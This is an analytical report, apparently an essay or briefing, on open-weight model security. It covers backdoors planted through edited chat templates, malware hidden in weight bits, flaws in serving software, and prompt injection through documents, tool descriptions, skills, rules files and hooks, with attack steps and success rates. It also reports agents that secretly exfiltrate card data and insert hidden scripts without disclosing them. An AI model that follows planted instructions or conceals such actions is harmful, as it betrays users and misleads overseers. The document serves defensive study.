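Chat templates are programs too, although they look like settings. Most are written in Jinja, a Python-like language for generating text. Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* explains a simplified template for Zephyr, a small chat model. A loop prints each message between a speaker marker and an end marker, and a condition then starts the assistant's turn if a reply is due.

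Templates for newer models can also check whether the agent has any tools, rewrite the tool definitions in the style the model was trained on, and insert today's date. According to NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf*, the template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, and every chat application needs an interpreter to run such scripts.

The template runs on every request because the model has no record of the conversation apart from the tokens it receives. When a user sends a third message, the template formats all five messages so far, including the model's two earlier replies. It therefore processes the user's words before the model does, and can change its output depending on them. It also writes the system prompt into the model's input. These are the opening instructions that developers train models to prioritize over a user's message.

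Many downloads store the template in the same file as the weights. GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, is designed to hold all the information needed to load a model in a single file, according to GGML's specification, *gguf.md*. The file contains a short header, then a block of metadata with the architecture, tokenizer settings and template, and then the weights.

Model developers usually release their weights at full precision. Other people then quantize them, storing each number in fewer bits, and publish the result as GGUF files. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, with 3,130 distinct chat templates. Anyone who republishes one of these files can edit its chat template as text without changing the weights.

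### A backdoor with unchanged weights

Fogel and colleagues, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research, tested what an attacker could achieve with that edit alone. Write $m$ for the conversation, $T(m)$ for the prompt that the original template produces, $t$ for a trigger phrase and $s$ for a hidden instruction. The altered template $T'$ is

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} s \oplus T(m) & \text{if } t \text{ appears in the user's latest message} \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

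where $\oplus$ means joining two pieces of text. The hidden instruction goes into the system prompt, ahead of anything the deploying company has written there. The user never sees it.

The user experiences this as a backdoor, and by one measure it is a better one than training can produce. Training keeps ordinary behaviour only within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean model's. Here the weights $\theta$ are the same and, without the trigger, so is the prompt. The distance is therefore exactly zero:

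$$D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid T'(m)),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid T(m))\big) = 0$$

The researchers used eighteen open models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with a clean and an altered template, both with and without the trigger, to check whether the trigger or the altered template had any effect alone. The triggers were phrases that users might type anyway, so the attacker doesn't need to be present when the backdoor activates.

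In the first experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to give wrong but plausible answers to factual questions. Each model answered 500 questions per condition. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger, and barely changed when only the trigger or only the altered template was present. It fell to 14.8% when both were present. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, one model said that Sydney is the capital of Australia and that Nikola Tesla moved to the United States in 1881 instead of 1884.

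Accuracy under attack varied widely around the average. Llama-3.1-70B answered 0.2% of questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B answered 67.6% correctly. Within the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, accuracy under attack fell steadily as model size increased. The researchers' explanation is that models that follow instructions better also follow hidden ones better. Their experiment doesn't prove this, but it is plausible because the attack consists only of an instruction.

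In the second experiment, the models were told to include a link chosen by the attacker. None did so in the three control conditions. With the altered template and the trigger, an average of 90% of answers contained the link when it was to be visible, 81% when it was to be hidden in the page's markup, and 67% when the model had to write it in encoded form. The paper's summary figure of over 80% therefore fits only the first two versions.

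Fogel and colleagues also ran three of the eighteen models on four serving programs: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Triggered accuracy stayed below 10% every time. Three models is a small sample, but there is good reason to expect the same from other models, because each program runs the template first and passes the model the same altered prompt.

### From wrong answers to agents

The same edit can direct an agent's actions. The researchers ran 3,868 episodes on two standard tests of agent security, using three models. On AgentDojo, where agents handle simulated banking, email and travel tasks, agents carried out the attacker's goal in 60.9% of triggered episodes with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. The second test, Agent Security Bench, measured whether the agent used a tool supplied by the attacker. Mistral-8B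 did so in 83% of triggered episodes. GPT-OSS-20B's rate was 33.5%, but it also used that tool 17.2% of the time with a clean template.

Both tests include defences against prompt injection. Most made little difference, because they mark or separate text from emails, web pages and tools, whereas the template's instruction arrives as part of the system prompt. The claim in the paper's abstract that the attack bypassed every defence tested is slightly too strong, because one defence cut Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36.2%, though it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary tasks. All these defences work on the prompt. The benchmark runs did not include a permission check on the agent's actions or a block on outbound connections, either of which could still stop the harm.

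Two demonstrations used real agent software. In one, a browser agent shopped at a mock store with invented card details. In all four triggered trials, it sent the customer's name, address and card data to the researchers' server when the payment form appeared, then completed the purchase as normal. In the other, the coding agent OpenHands built a web application and, in all five triggered trials, added a line that loaded a script from the researchers' server. The agent did not mention this line when it explained its changes. In both cases, the template supplied only the instruction. Stealing the card data also required a tool that could run code in the browser and an unblocked connection to the researchers' server.

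The researchers uploaded several such files to Hugging Face to see whether anyone would notice. The site scans uploads for known malware, unsafe pickles and other dangerous file contents, but it flagged none of the files. The altered template contains no malware, and the scanners treat it as a setting. When the team reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes an application for running models locally, said that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

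A separate study, *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), had the same result with Hugging Face's scanners. Its template adds a hidden instruction to every prompt that tells the model to check for the trigger. This makes the template simpler but changes ordinary prompts too. In tests of six open and three closed models on text-classification tasks, the attack had success rates of up to 100%. A language model asked to identify malicious templates caught only a small fraction of them. The results for closed models are less worrying in practice, since a company that hosts its own model also controls the template, and an outsider can't normally replace it.

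### Telling a bad template from bad weights

Suppose a company notices that its model gives wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears. A backdoor in the weights would look like this, so the company might retrain or discard the model. A cheaper first step would be to change one part of the system and keep the others, to find out which part causes the problem.

If the company restores the developer's original template and the wrong answers stop, the template was the cause. One of the four conditions that Fogel and colleagues tested on every model combined the trigger with a clean template, and accuracy stayed normal. If the wrong answers continue, the template was not the cause, and the likely sources are the weights or the serving software. The same swap could show whether the template contributed to the insecure code that CrowdStrike got from DeepSeek-R1.

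Replacing the weights would not remove the hidden instruction, which is stored outside them. The attack works only if the model follows that instruction, but the experiment succeeded with eighteen sets of weights that nobody had tampered with. A newer model that follows instructions more reliably might be more vulnerable. Further safety training would also leave the instruction in place, and a check that compares only the weights with the developer's originals would miss it.

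Repairing the template takes minutes because it is readable text, but finding the problem is harder. The added block was under ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds, and ordinary templates also contain conditions that depend on the messages. A company can compare its copy with the developer's, but many organisations change their templates for legitimate reasons, so someone still has to read any differences.

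### When a template runs code on the host

A malicious template can also execute code on the host computer. The 2024 flaw CVE-2024-34359 allowed this in llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-34359 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the package took the chat template from a GGUF file and ran it in Jinja without a sandbox to limit what it could access. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) rates the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10.

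The package read the template when it loaded the model but rendered it when it built a prompt, so the hostile code could run at the first chat request, before the model had computed anything. The code would still have run if a user had swapped in any other weights.

The maintainers fixed the flaw in May 2024 by restricting what templates could do. The same mistake appeared in SGLang, where one server function rendered templates without a sandbox. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, published a warning in April 2026 and recommended Jinja's sandboxed mode. *CVE-2026-5760*, an entry in the security company Wiz's database, lists SGLang versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

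Sandboxing does not stop hidden instructions. The template in Fogel and colleagues' study looks for a phrase and adds text, and a template engine must allow both operations to format a conversation. The script never touches the host's files or network, so the sandbox does not block it. The harm comes when the model later reads the added text and acts on it. A fully patched installation of llama-cpp-python is therefore still open to the 2026 attack, even though it is safe from the 2024 flaw.

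The two attacks also differ in what limits the damage. Code that escapes from a template runs with the serving software's permissions, even if the model has no tools. A hidden instruction can only change what the model writes, and in an agent it can cause harm only through the tools that the scaffolding provides. If a user runs the altered model as a plain chatbot, the attacker can give the user wrong answers and bad links but can't access the user's files.

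### Malware stored in the weight values

An attacker can also hide a malicious program in the weights by replacing the last binary digit of individual weights with bits of the program. In a 32-bit weight, changing that digit alters the value by roughly one part in ten million, so the model will behave much as before. At one bit per weight, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 875 megabytes, far more than most malware needs.

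The stored program does nothing by itself, because the serving software multiplies and adds the weights and never treats their digits as instructions for the processor. Fogel and colleagues, who cite earlier research on such attacks, describe the model in this case as an inert carrier. The malware can cause harm only if a separate program on the same machine collects the digits, reassembles the malware and runs it. That program could come from a malicious pickle, custom model code or an infection unrelated to the model.

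Hiding malware in a model's weights makes it harder to detect. The program that extracts it can be small and contain nothing that a malware scanner recognises, while most of the malware arrives inside a file that the victim meant to download. The safetensors format doesn't prevent this because it preserves every digit of the weights, but quantization usually does because it rounds the weights and discards the digits that held the malware.

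Behavioural tests can't find malware stored this way, with or without a trigger, because it isn't part of the model's behaviour. An investigator would have to check the weights' digits for unusual statistical patterns or find the program that extracts the malware. Removing either the altered weights or the extractor prevents the attack if the extractor hasn't run yet. Once it has, the malware is an ordinary program on the machine, and deleting the model doesn't remove it.

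## Serving software, hosted services and the question of phoning home

Companies that download a Chinese model often ask whether it will send their data to China. The weights can't do this by themselves. But "DeepSeek" refers to a chat app and an online service as well as downloadable weights, and the app sends what users type to DeepSeek. Where a prompt goes depends on who runs the serving software and what else that software does.

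### The same weights in three places

| Where the model runs | Whose code handles the prompt | Who receives the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's app or API | The maker's | The maker |
| Another company's servers | The host's, often built on an open-source serving program | The host, and anyone the host shares data with |
| The user's own machine | A serving program that the user installed | Nobody else, unless a program on the machine sends it out or outsiders can connect |

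A model's maker usually offers an app and an API, a connection through which other companies' programs send requests to its servers. In both cases the maker's software handles the prompt, and the maker decides what to keep. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, notes that an API request often includes background data and the conversation so far, along with the question. For DeepSeek's V3 model, that can total 100,000 words. A start-up that builds a coding assistant on this API sends DeepSeek pieces of its own code with every request.

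Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, believes the Chinese state can get such data, because a 2017 law requires Chinese companies to assist its intelligence work. The article cites no case in which officials used that power to get prompts from an AI company, though a user would be unlikely to find out if they had. Some users don't know that their text goes to China, because several US developers have built products that forward requests to model makers' servers there, and users can't tell from the brand who receives their text.

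Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US-based servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Alibaba trained the original weights but doesn't run the servers or operate the system, and Airbnb has never paid a Chinese developer. Guests' messages go to Airbnb and the company whose servers it uses. Either could keep or leak them, as it could with an American model.

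A well-known host offers some assurance about where the data goes, but not about how the model behaves. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (August 2026) notes that Microsoft announced it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it. Microsoft's documentation now says that the company has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, including the open Chinese ones, and leaves evaluation to the customer. Hosts may also have dealings with a model's maker. The licence for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, requires any hosting business with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and customers might never see its terms.

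Running a model on the user's own machine doesn't require any other company's involvement. In Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*, Jason Martin of the security company HiddenLayer says a model installed on the user's premises won't transmit data to China by itself. China's military apparently relies on models being able to run without outside contact. IANS reports that one military project requires models from four Chinese developers to work on an isolated network, where a model that needed to contact its developer would fail.

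Switching models within the same program can change who receives the user's data. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, also offers models in the cloud. Its developers say that they don't see prompts to local models, and that prompts to cloud models go to their servers, which process them without storing them.

### Logs and telemetry

A serving program handles every prompt and reply as plain text, and it can do whatever any other program on the machine can do. It can write conversations to a log that stays on the disk after the chat ends, and a backup or monitoring tool may copy that log elsewhere. The weights don't change during use, so they keep no record of a conversation.

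Serving programs can also send data to their own developers (telemetry). vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* says that this widely used program sends usage data by default. The published example includes the cloud provider, the type and number of processors and graphics cards, the memory, the model's architecture and various settings, but no prompts or replies. Users can turn the reporting off. Under Ollama's *Privacy Policy*, the company may collect the app's version and a count of requests, but no content from local conversations.

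This is literally phoning home, but the data goes to the people who wrote the serving software, whether the weights came from Meta or Alibaba. A company that notices unexpected traffic from a machine running Qwen should find out which program is sending it before blaming the model. One way is to load different weights into the same software. If the traffic continues, the Qwen weights weren't the cause.

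### Flaws in serving programs

A bug in the serving software can let an attacker steal conversations, whichever model is running. *Bleeding Llama*, published by the data-security company Cyera in May 2026, describes such a bug in Ollama. Ollama can convert an uploaded model file to lower precision. The file states how much data it contains, and Ollama did not check this figure. If the figure was too high, Ollama read past the end of the file's data and copied whatever was next in its memory into the new model file. The attacker could then use Ollama's ordinary feature for publishing models to send that file to a server they controlled.

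OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, says the stolen memory could include passwords for other services, system prompts and the conversations of people using the server at the time. Version 0.17.1 fixed the bug. The malicious file needed no executable code, so a format that excludes code protects users only if the program reading it checks the file's description of its own contents.

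A researcher using AI had already found a very similar weakness in the same part of Ollama. *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) records that CERT/CC notified Ollama in February and got no reply. CERT/CC published its warning in April without a patch and advised users to restrict who could upload models.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, a flaw in vLLM let attackers run code on the server when combined with a second bug, in software that decodes media. vLLM responded to an invalid image with an error message that revealed a memory address. Operating systems make these addresses unpredictable so that bugs are harder to exploit, and the leak cut the number of guesses an attacker needed to find the right one from 4 billion to about eight. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because the attack requires no login and no action by a user. Version 0.14.1 of vLLM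 fixed it.

Another vLLM bug let a downloaded model take over the server that loaded it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an attacker could exploit versions before 0.22.0 by publishing a malicious model on Hugging Face. The attack worked only if vLLM was running in Python's optimised mode, because the programmers had written a security check as an assertion, a kind of test that Python skips in that mode. A malicious package could have run code on the server to send the user's data anywhere. Because the attack depended on this bug, the same weights would have been harmless in a fixed version of vLLM.

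### Servers open to the internet

Data can also leave a private server when strangers connect and request it. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Cyera's advisory says Ollama is open by default, which conflicts with both the vulnerability record and the largest survey of exposed servers.

*Silent Brothers*, a survey by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Many were open only briefly, with 36% observed just once, while about 23,000 hosts (13%) accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The number open on any one day was therefore probably well below 175,000. Cyera put the number of reachable hosts at about 300,000 in May 2026 but didn't explain in its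 advisory how it got that figure.

A stranger who finds an open host can use it to write spam or phishing messages, and the owner pays for the electricity. If the owner has connected the model to company documents, the stranger may be able to ask for a summary of a project plan or for any passwords in the files. Blocking outbound connections wouldn't prevent this, just as it wouldn't stop a public chatbot from leaking its fine-tuning data. Requiring a login or restoring the original setting would help.

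SentinelLABS found that more than 48% of the hosts advertised support for tool calls, and it considers exposed tools the most severe risk in the survey. Advertised support means that the model on the host can write tool calls in a format the server recognises. Running those calls requires scaffolding, which may be on another machine or may not exist, so 48% probably overstates how many hosts would run a command for a stranger.

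The most common models on these hosts were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2, in that order. Operators who ran American models had made the same mistake as those who ran Chinese ones, and switching from one to the other would not have corrected it.

### What a ban on the DeepSeek app covers

The distinction between a service and its weights has mattered most for DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House Select Committee on China in April 2025, reported that DeepSeek passed Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a company that the US government had designated a Chinese military company. It also reported that DeepSeek shaped its answers to match Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The data transfer comes from the service, but the propaganda could come from the service's filters, the weights or both.

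Governments responded mainly by restricting DeepSeek's use in official work. Fedasiuk lists state bans in Virginia, Texas and New York, and two proposed federal laws. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act would ban it from federal employees' work devices, and the No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban to all federal agency operations.

Keeping the DeepSeek app off a device prevents an employee from sending data through it. The same employee may still use an American company's product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers. DeepSeek receives no data from that product, but the weights still carry the behaviour they learned in training, including the tendency CrowdStrike found in R1 to write less secure code for customers whom Beijing considers sensitive.

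US government tests found other differences in behaviour, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, found that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers. Fedasiuk adds that R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for similar American models. To the extent that this behaviour comes from training, moving the model to an American server does not change it.

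Even if DeepSeek published flawless weights, its app would still send every prompt to a company that Chinese law can compel to cooperate, so a ministry would have the same reason to keep the app off its phones.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In 2026, the argument spread from DeepSeek to Chinese open-weight models in general, especially after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Lawfare reported that the Trump administration was considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

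People who see little special risk in the weights point out that a model running on one's own machine doesn't transmit anything by itself. Martin goes further, saying that nothing in the weights makes a Chinese model more likely to compromise its user. Gradient Flow agrees, and treats the security work as the same for Qwen as for Llama: checking that the file is the one the developer released, tracking its origin and testing it thoroughly.

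The claim about transmission follows from what weights are, but the wider claim needs evidence. HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no backdoors or vulnerabilities specific to its country of origin. That examination appears to predate CrowdStrike's tests, which found a difference connected with Chinese politics. Failing to find a backdoor is also weak evidence against one with a precise trigger. The advice about testing still applies to models from any country.

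The fullest statement of the opposing view is the November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China. They write that a company that adopts a model also takes on the influence of the people who trained it, including choices that affect how it carries out tasks. They add that others can adapt a model, rename it and build it into new products without disclosing where it came from. Their example is Composer 2, the main model in the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the original.

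According to IANS, the committees accept that hosting the models in the United States makes it much less likely that user data will go straight to China. Their report does not argue that the weights send data there. In their fifth finding, they warn that Chinese models are becoming more capable and can behave differently from others in ways that ordinary tests may miss. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the evidence on risk: the research on politically triggered insecure code, and an assessment that the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Someone could also cut that model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

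The evidence about insecure code matters to a company that uses a Chinese model to write software. The evidence about Zhipu concerns attackers who run the model on their own machines, and it would be just as worrying if no American business used the model. It is a reason to strengthen defences against cyberattacks, but it doesn't show whether Airbnb's assistant treats guests properly.

The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The comparison is strongest on the difficulty of removal, though the evidence there is mixed. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. The comparison is weaker on spying, because downloaded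 weights, unlike network equipment, do not run their maker's software or carry live traffic.

Most of the proposed rules depend either on where the data goes or on where the model came from. Fedasiuk wants to prohibit federal contractors and others handling sensitive government information from using AI that processes data on servers in, or accessible to, adversary countries. The House report recommends keeping Chinese-developed models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, wherever they run. A contractor running Qwen on its own servers in Ohio could comply with Fedasiuk's rule but would violate the House report's.

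Fedasiuk's rule addresses concerns about data better, because it also covers an American-branded app that forwards prompts to China. It does not address slanted answers or insecure code from weights on a local server. The House rule does, but nationality is a crude substitute for behaviour, since the rule would exclude Chinese models and admit American ones regardless of how they performed in tests. Two other recommendations in the report deal with behaviour more directly: systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known about Moonshot's model from the start.

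Just Security takes a position between these two. It agrees that a model on American hardware sends no data to China, but says this "is not enough" because the model still reflects party positions and is unusually open to prompt injection. It rejects an immediate ban, partly because nobody can recall weights already downloaded. It wants the US government to test the models and publish the results first, then turn the tests into standards for models from any country, and only then restrict those that fail. It estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

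This is the most promising of the proposals for dealing with behaviour, because it ties restrictions to what testers have measured. But it relies too much on tests to detect backdoors, since a model whose backdoor has a rare trigger could still pass.

Just Security also conflates a company with its model. It says that Cursor and another coding platform have integrated Zhipu's models, so "Chinese systems" may process millions of fragments of American code each day. Zhipu receives that code if it runs the servers, but if an American host runs them, a model trained in China processes the code without Zhipu seeing it. The same problem affects one of the legal precedents it cites, the 2024 ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software. The Commerce Department acted because Russian law could compel Kaspersky to cooperate with intelligence services while its product had privileged access to users' systems.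 That reasoning fits DeepSeek's app well, but it doesn't fit a copy of DeepSeek's weights on someone else's server, which DeepSeek can't access.

Some of the dispute is about economics and would continue even if everyone agreed on whether Chinese weights are safe to use. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* for the think tank CSIS, warns that the frontier models America has bet on could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that fear of open models is itself helping China gain ground.

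On security, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Martin is right that weights alone transmit nothing, and training does affect behaviour wherever the weights run, as the House chairmen say. Neither point covers what happens when a company gives the model tools. An agent's scaffolding can turn the model's text into an upload, even on a server the company owns.

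## Threats that arise in agent scaffolding

A company with trustworthy weights, an unmodified package and fully patched serving software can still lose its files through an agent. The scaffolding puts text written by strangers into the model's prompt and turns the model's output into actions. It also runs some commands at set points without involving the model. Attackers can exploit either the model or these commands, but a better model helps only against attacks that have to pass through it.

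### From a court filing to a sent email

In a prompt injection, the model reads instructions planted in some content and follows them as if its user had given them. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, give the example of a legal assistant that can search documents and send email. A lawyer asks it for precedents on witness testimony, and an attacker has planted an instruction in a public court filing on that subject. In a complete agent, the attack would run like this:

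1. The scaffolding builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the tool definitions and the lawyer's request.
2. The model returns a tool call asking for a document search, and the scaffolding runs it. The results include the attacker's filing.
3. The scaffolding adds the results to the prompt. The chat template marks them as coming from a tool, but they are now tokens in the same sequence as the lawyer's request.
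4. The model computes its next tokens from the whole sequence. The planted instruction makes a particular output more likely: a call to the email tool, with confidential witness details in the body and an outside address as the recipient.
5. The parser finds a well-formed tool call. Nothing in the call shows whether the lawyer or the filing prompted it.
6. The scaffolding applies its permission rules, if it has any for email, and sends the message.
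7. The model receives confirmation that the email went out and carries on with the list of precedents, which may be all the lawyer sees.

Nothing has left the firm until step 6. The weights $\theta$ never change. Write $c$ for the prompt without the planted instruction, $c'$ for the prompt with it, and $a$ for the attacker's tool call. The attack works if

$$p_\theta(a \mid c') \gg p_\theta(a \mid c)$$

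A backdoor satisfies a similar inequality, but only because someone altered the weights to react to the trigger. Here a model without a backdoor reacts because its developer trained it to follow instructions. Further training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in tool results, which lowers the left-hand side of the inequality. But Bazinska and colleagues point out that a language model has no programmed way to separate data from instructions. They regard this weakness as an insecure feature rather than a bug to patch, because following instructions in ordinary language also makes the model useful.

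The probability of harm is a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm}) = r \cdot q \cdot e$$

Here $r$ is the probability that the agent reads the planted text, $q$ the probability that the model then writes the attacker's tool call, and $e$ the probability that the scaffolding carries out the call and the action succeeds. If the agent reads the filing half the time, the model then writes the call one time in five, and nothing blocks the email, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. The choice of model mostly affects $q$. The scaffolding sets $e$, strongly affects $r$, and can also change $q$ through the other text it puts in the prompt.

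Researchers therefore have to decide which of these events counts as a successful attack. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) runs 20 scenarios in which one tool's output contains the injection. It counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's chosen text appears in the arguments of a real tool call, so repeating the instruction in the answer does not count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a large public competition, uses one judge to assess the action and another to assess the visible reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, compared with 1% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Attack success rates can therefore differ this much even among models not known to contain a backdoor.

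### Tools, skills and rules files

Planted instructions can also arrive in tools the user has installed. The scaffolding usually copies each tool's description into the prompt at the start of a session, so a hostile description can influence the model before it has called any tool. In another example from Bazinska and colleagues, a user asks for the weekend weather in Rome. An instruction in the description of a third-party weather tool leads the model to send the tool the user's chat history along with the request.

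An attacker can also poison a rules file. Coding agents read these files to learn a team's standards, and teams often copy them from public repositories. In Bazinska and colleagues' example, a poisoned rules file leads an AI code reviewer to propose a fix that would send the developer's settings to an outside server. This reviewer has no tools, so the settings are sent only if a developer accepts the fix.

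Skills are instruction files, sometimes with scripts, that tell an agent how to do a particular job. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares skills with email and web pages as channels for attacking OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer. Its 120 test cases, 40 for each channel, are set in five kinds of workplace. Each case is a conversation of up to 64 turns in which the agent does about 45 turns of ordinary work before it encounters the planted content. The researchers ran every case three times and took the majority result.

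Attacks through skill files succeeded in 75.5% of cases on average across five models, compared with 60.5% through email and 43.0% through web pages. The ranking was the same for all five models. Wei and colleagues attribute it to differences in trust. An agent, they say, treats a skill file as its operating procedure, an email as a message from a colleague and a web page as outside material to check against local files. A model that has learned to distrust web pages may therefore still be easy to attack through a skill file.

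Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate, at 40.0%. It never forwarded credentials to an outsider or destroyed files, but in 65% of the data-theft cases it put secret values into a document or email draft that the user had asked for. These cases are harder to refuse because writing the draft is legitimate and only some of the content is wrong.

The rest of the workspace also affects the result. In eight cases, Wei et al. replaced coworkers' names in the files with job titles, keeping the model and the attacker's content the same. Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 planted secrets when the files used names, but only 19 when they used titles. The researchers think the model had been trusting emails whose sender matched a name it had already seen. Eight cases is a small sample, but the drop is large.

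A tool's code can also be malicious even when its description is harmless. The code can then do harm when the model calls the tool for an ordinary reason. Training the model to resist planted instructions doesn't protect against this if the model never sees the code.

| Route into the agent | How it takes effect | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Web page, email or document | The scaffolding adds it to the prompt as a tool result | Follow the planted instruction |
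| Tool description, skill or rules file | The scaffolding adds it to the prompt as guidance | Follow the planted instruction |
| Malicious code in a project | It runs when the agent builds or tests the project | Run the project without noticing the code |
| Malicious code in a tool | It runs when the agent uses the tool | Call the tool for a normal reason |
| Hook | The scaffolding runs it when a set event occurs | Nothing, unless the event is itself a tool call |

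### Hooks

A hook is an entry in the scaffolding's configuration that links an event to a command. The event might be the start of a session, a tool call or a file edit. Developers use hooks for chores such as formatting code after each edit. When the event occurs, the scaffolding runs the command as a separate program on the user's machine. The model doesn't select the command and may receive no record that it ran.

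*A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that use hooks. The attacker publishes a harmless plugin, waits for people to install it and then releases an update that adds a hook. In a test with Claude Code, the scaffolding loaded the new hooks without notifying the user or asking them to approve the new commands.

The researchers wrote 40 attack cases with ten kinds of goal, including stealing credentials, altering source code and loosening the agent's permission settings. They ran each case in 25 combinations of scaffolding and model, for a total of 1,000 runs, all on machines with fake data. They checked separately for the actual effect, since a command can start and still fail. The attacks succeeded in 77.0% of runs overall, ranging from 52.5% in Claude Code to 92.5% in an agent called Hermes.

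The defenses that stopped the attacks were mostly outside the model. In Codex CLI, every attempt to take remote control of the machine or to make the attack permanent failed, while half of the attempts to steal data succeeded. Li and colleagues attribute the lower success rates for remote control and persistence to network rules, file permissions and isolation. In the earlier product, $q$ drops out, leaving the probability that the event occurs and the probability that the command then works.

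The 77.0% applies only after a victim has installed the plugin and accepted the update. Li and colleagues did not measure how often that would happen in a real marketplace, so the figure does not estimate how likely a user is to suffer such an attack.

### Swapping one layer at a time

Comparing finished products doesn't show whether a risk comes from the model or the scaffolding. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) planted malicious code in software projects and had coding agents work on them. The attacks succeeded in 75.0% of attempts against DeepSeek's agent running a DeepSeek model, and in 64.7% against Claude Code running an Anthropic model. Both the scaffolding and the model differed, so either or both could explain the lower rate.

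Researchers can separate the two by swapping one part and keeping the other. Suppose they test models A and B in two scaffoldings and get these attack success rates:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding 1 | 60% | 30% |
| Scaffolding 2 | 40% | 10% |

With the scaffolding fixed, changing from model A to model B lowers the rate by 30 percentage points in both rows. With the model fixed, changing from scaffolding 1 to scaffolding 2 lowers it by 20 points in both columns. Together, these two effects account for the whole drop from 60% to 10%.

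The two contributions add up because there is no interaction, which means that the effect of changing the model is the same in both scaffoldings. With $R_{A1}$ for the rate of model A in scaffolding 1, and so on, the interaction is

$$I = (R_{A1} - R_{B1}) - (R_{A2} - R_{B2}) = 30 - 30 = 0$$

In real systems, the model and scaffolding will often interact. Suppose scaffolding 2 instead contained a permission check that blocked half of all harmful tool calls, whichever model wrote them. Model A's rate would fall from 60% to 30% and B's from 30% to 15%. The check halves both rates but removes 30 points from one and 15 from the other, so $I$ is 15 and the scaffolding's effect in percentage points depends on the model.

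An interaction is also harder to measure than an average effect. With 100 independent attempts in each cell of the table, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points for the average effect of the model and about 17 points for the interaction. The interaction's margin is always twice as wide because the interaction is the difference between two differences, while the average effect is half their sum. A study large enough to show that models differ may therefore be too small to show whether the difference depends on the scaffolding.

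These shares also depend on what the researchers compare. Scaffolding will look unimportant if they compare two similar scaffoldings. But if one scaffolding had no tools, attempts to steal files through that agent would always fail, whatever the model, and scaffolding would look decisive.

### Why poisoned projects and hooks give opposite answers

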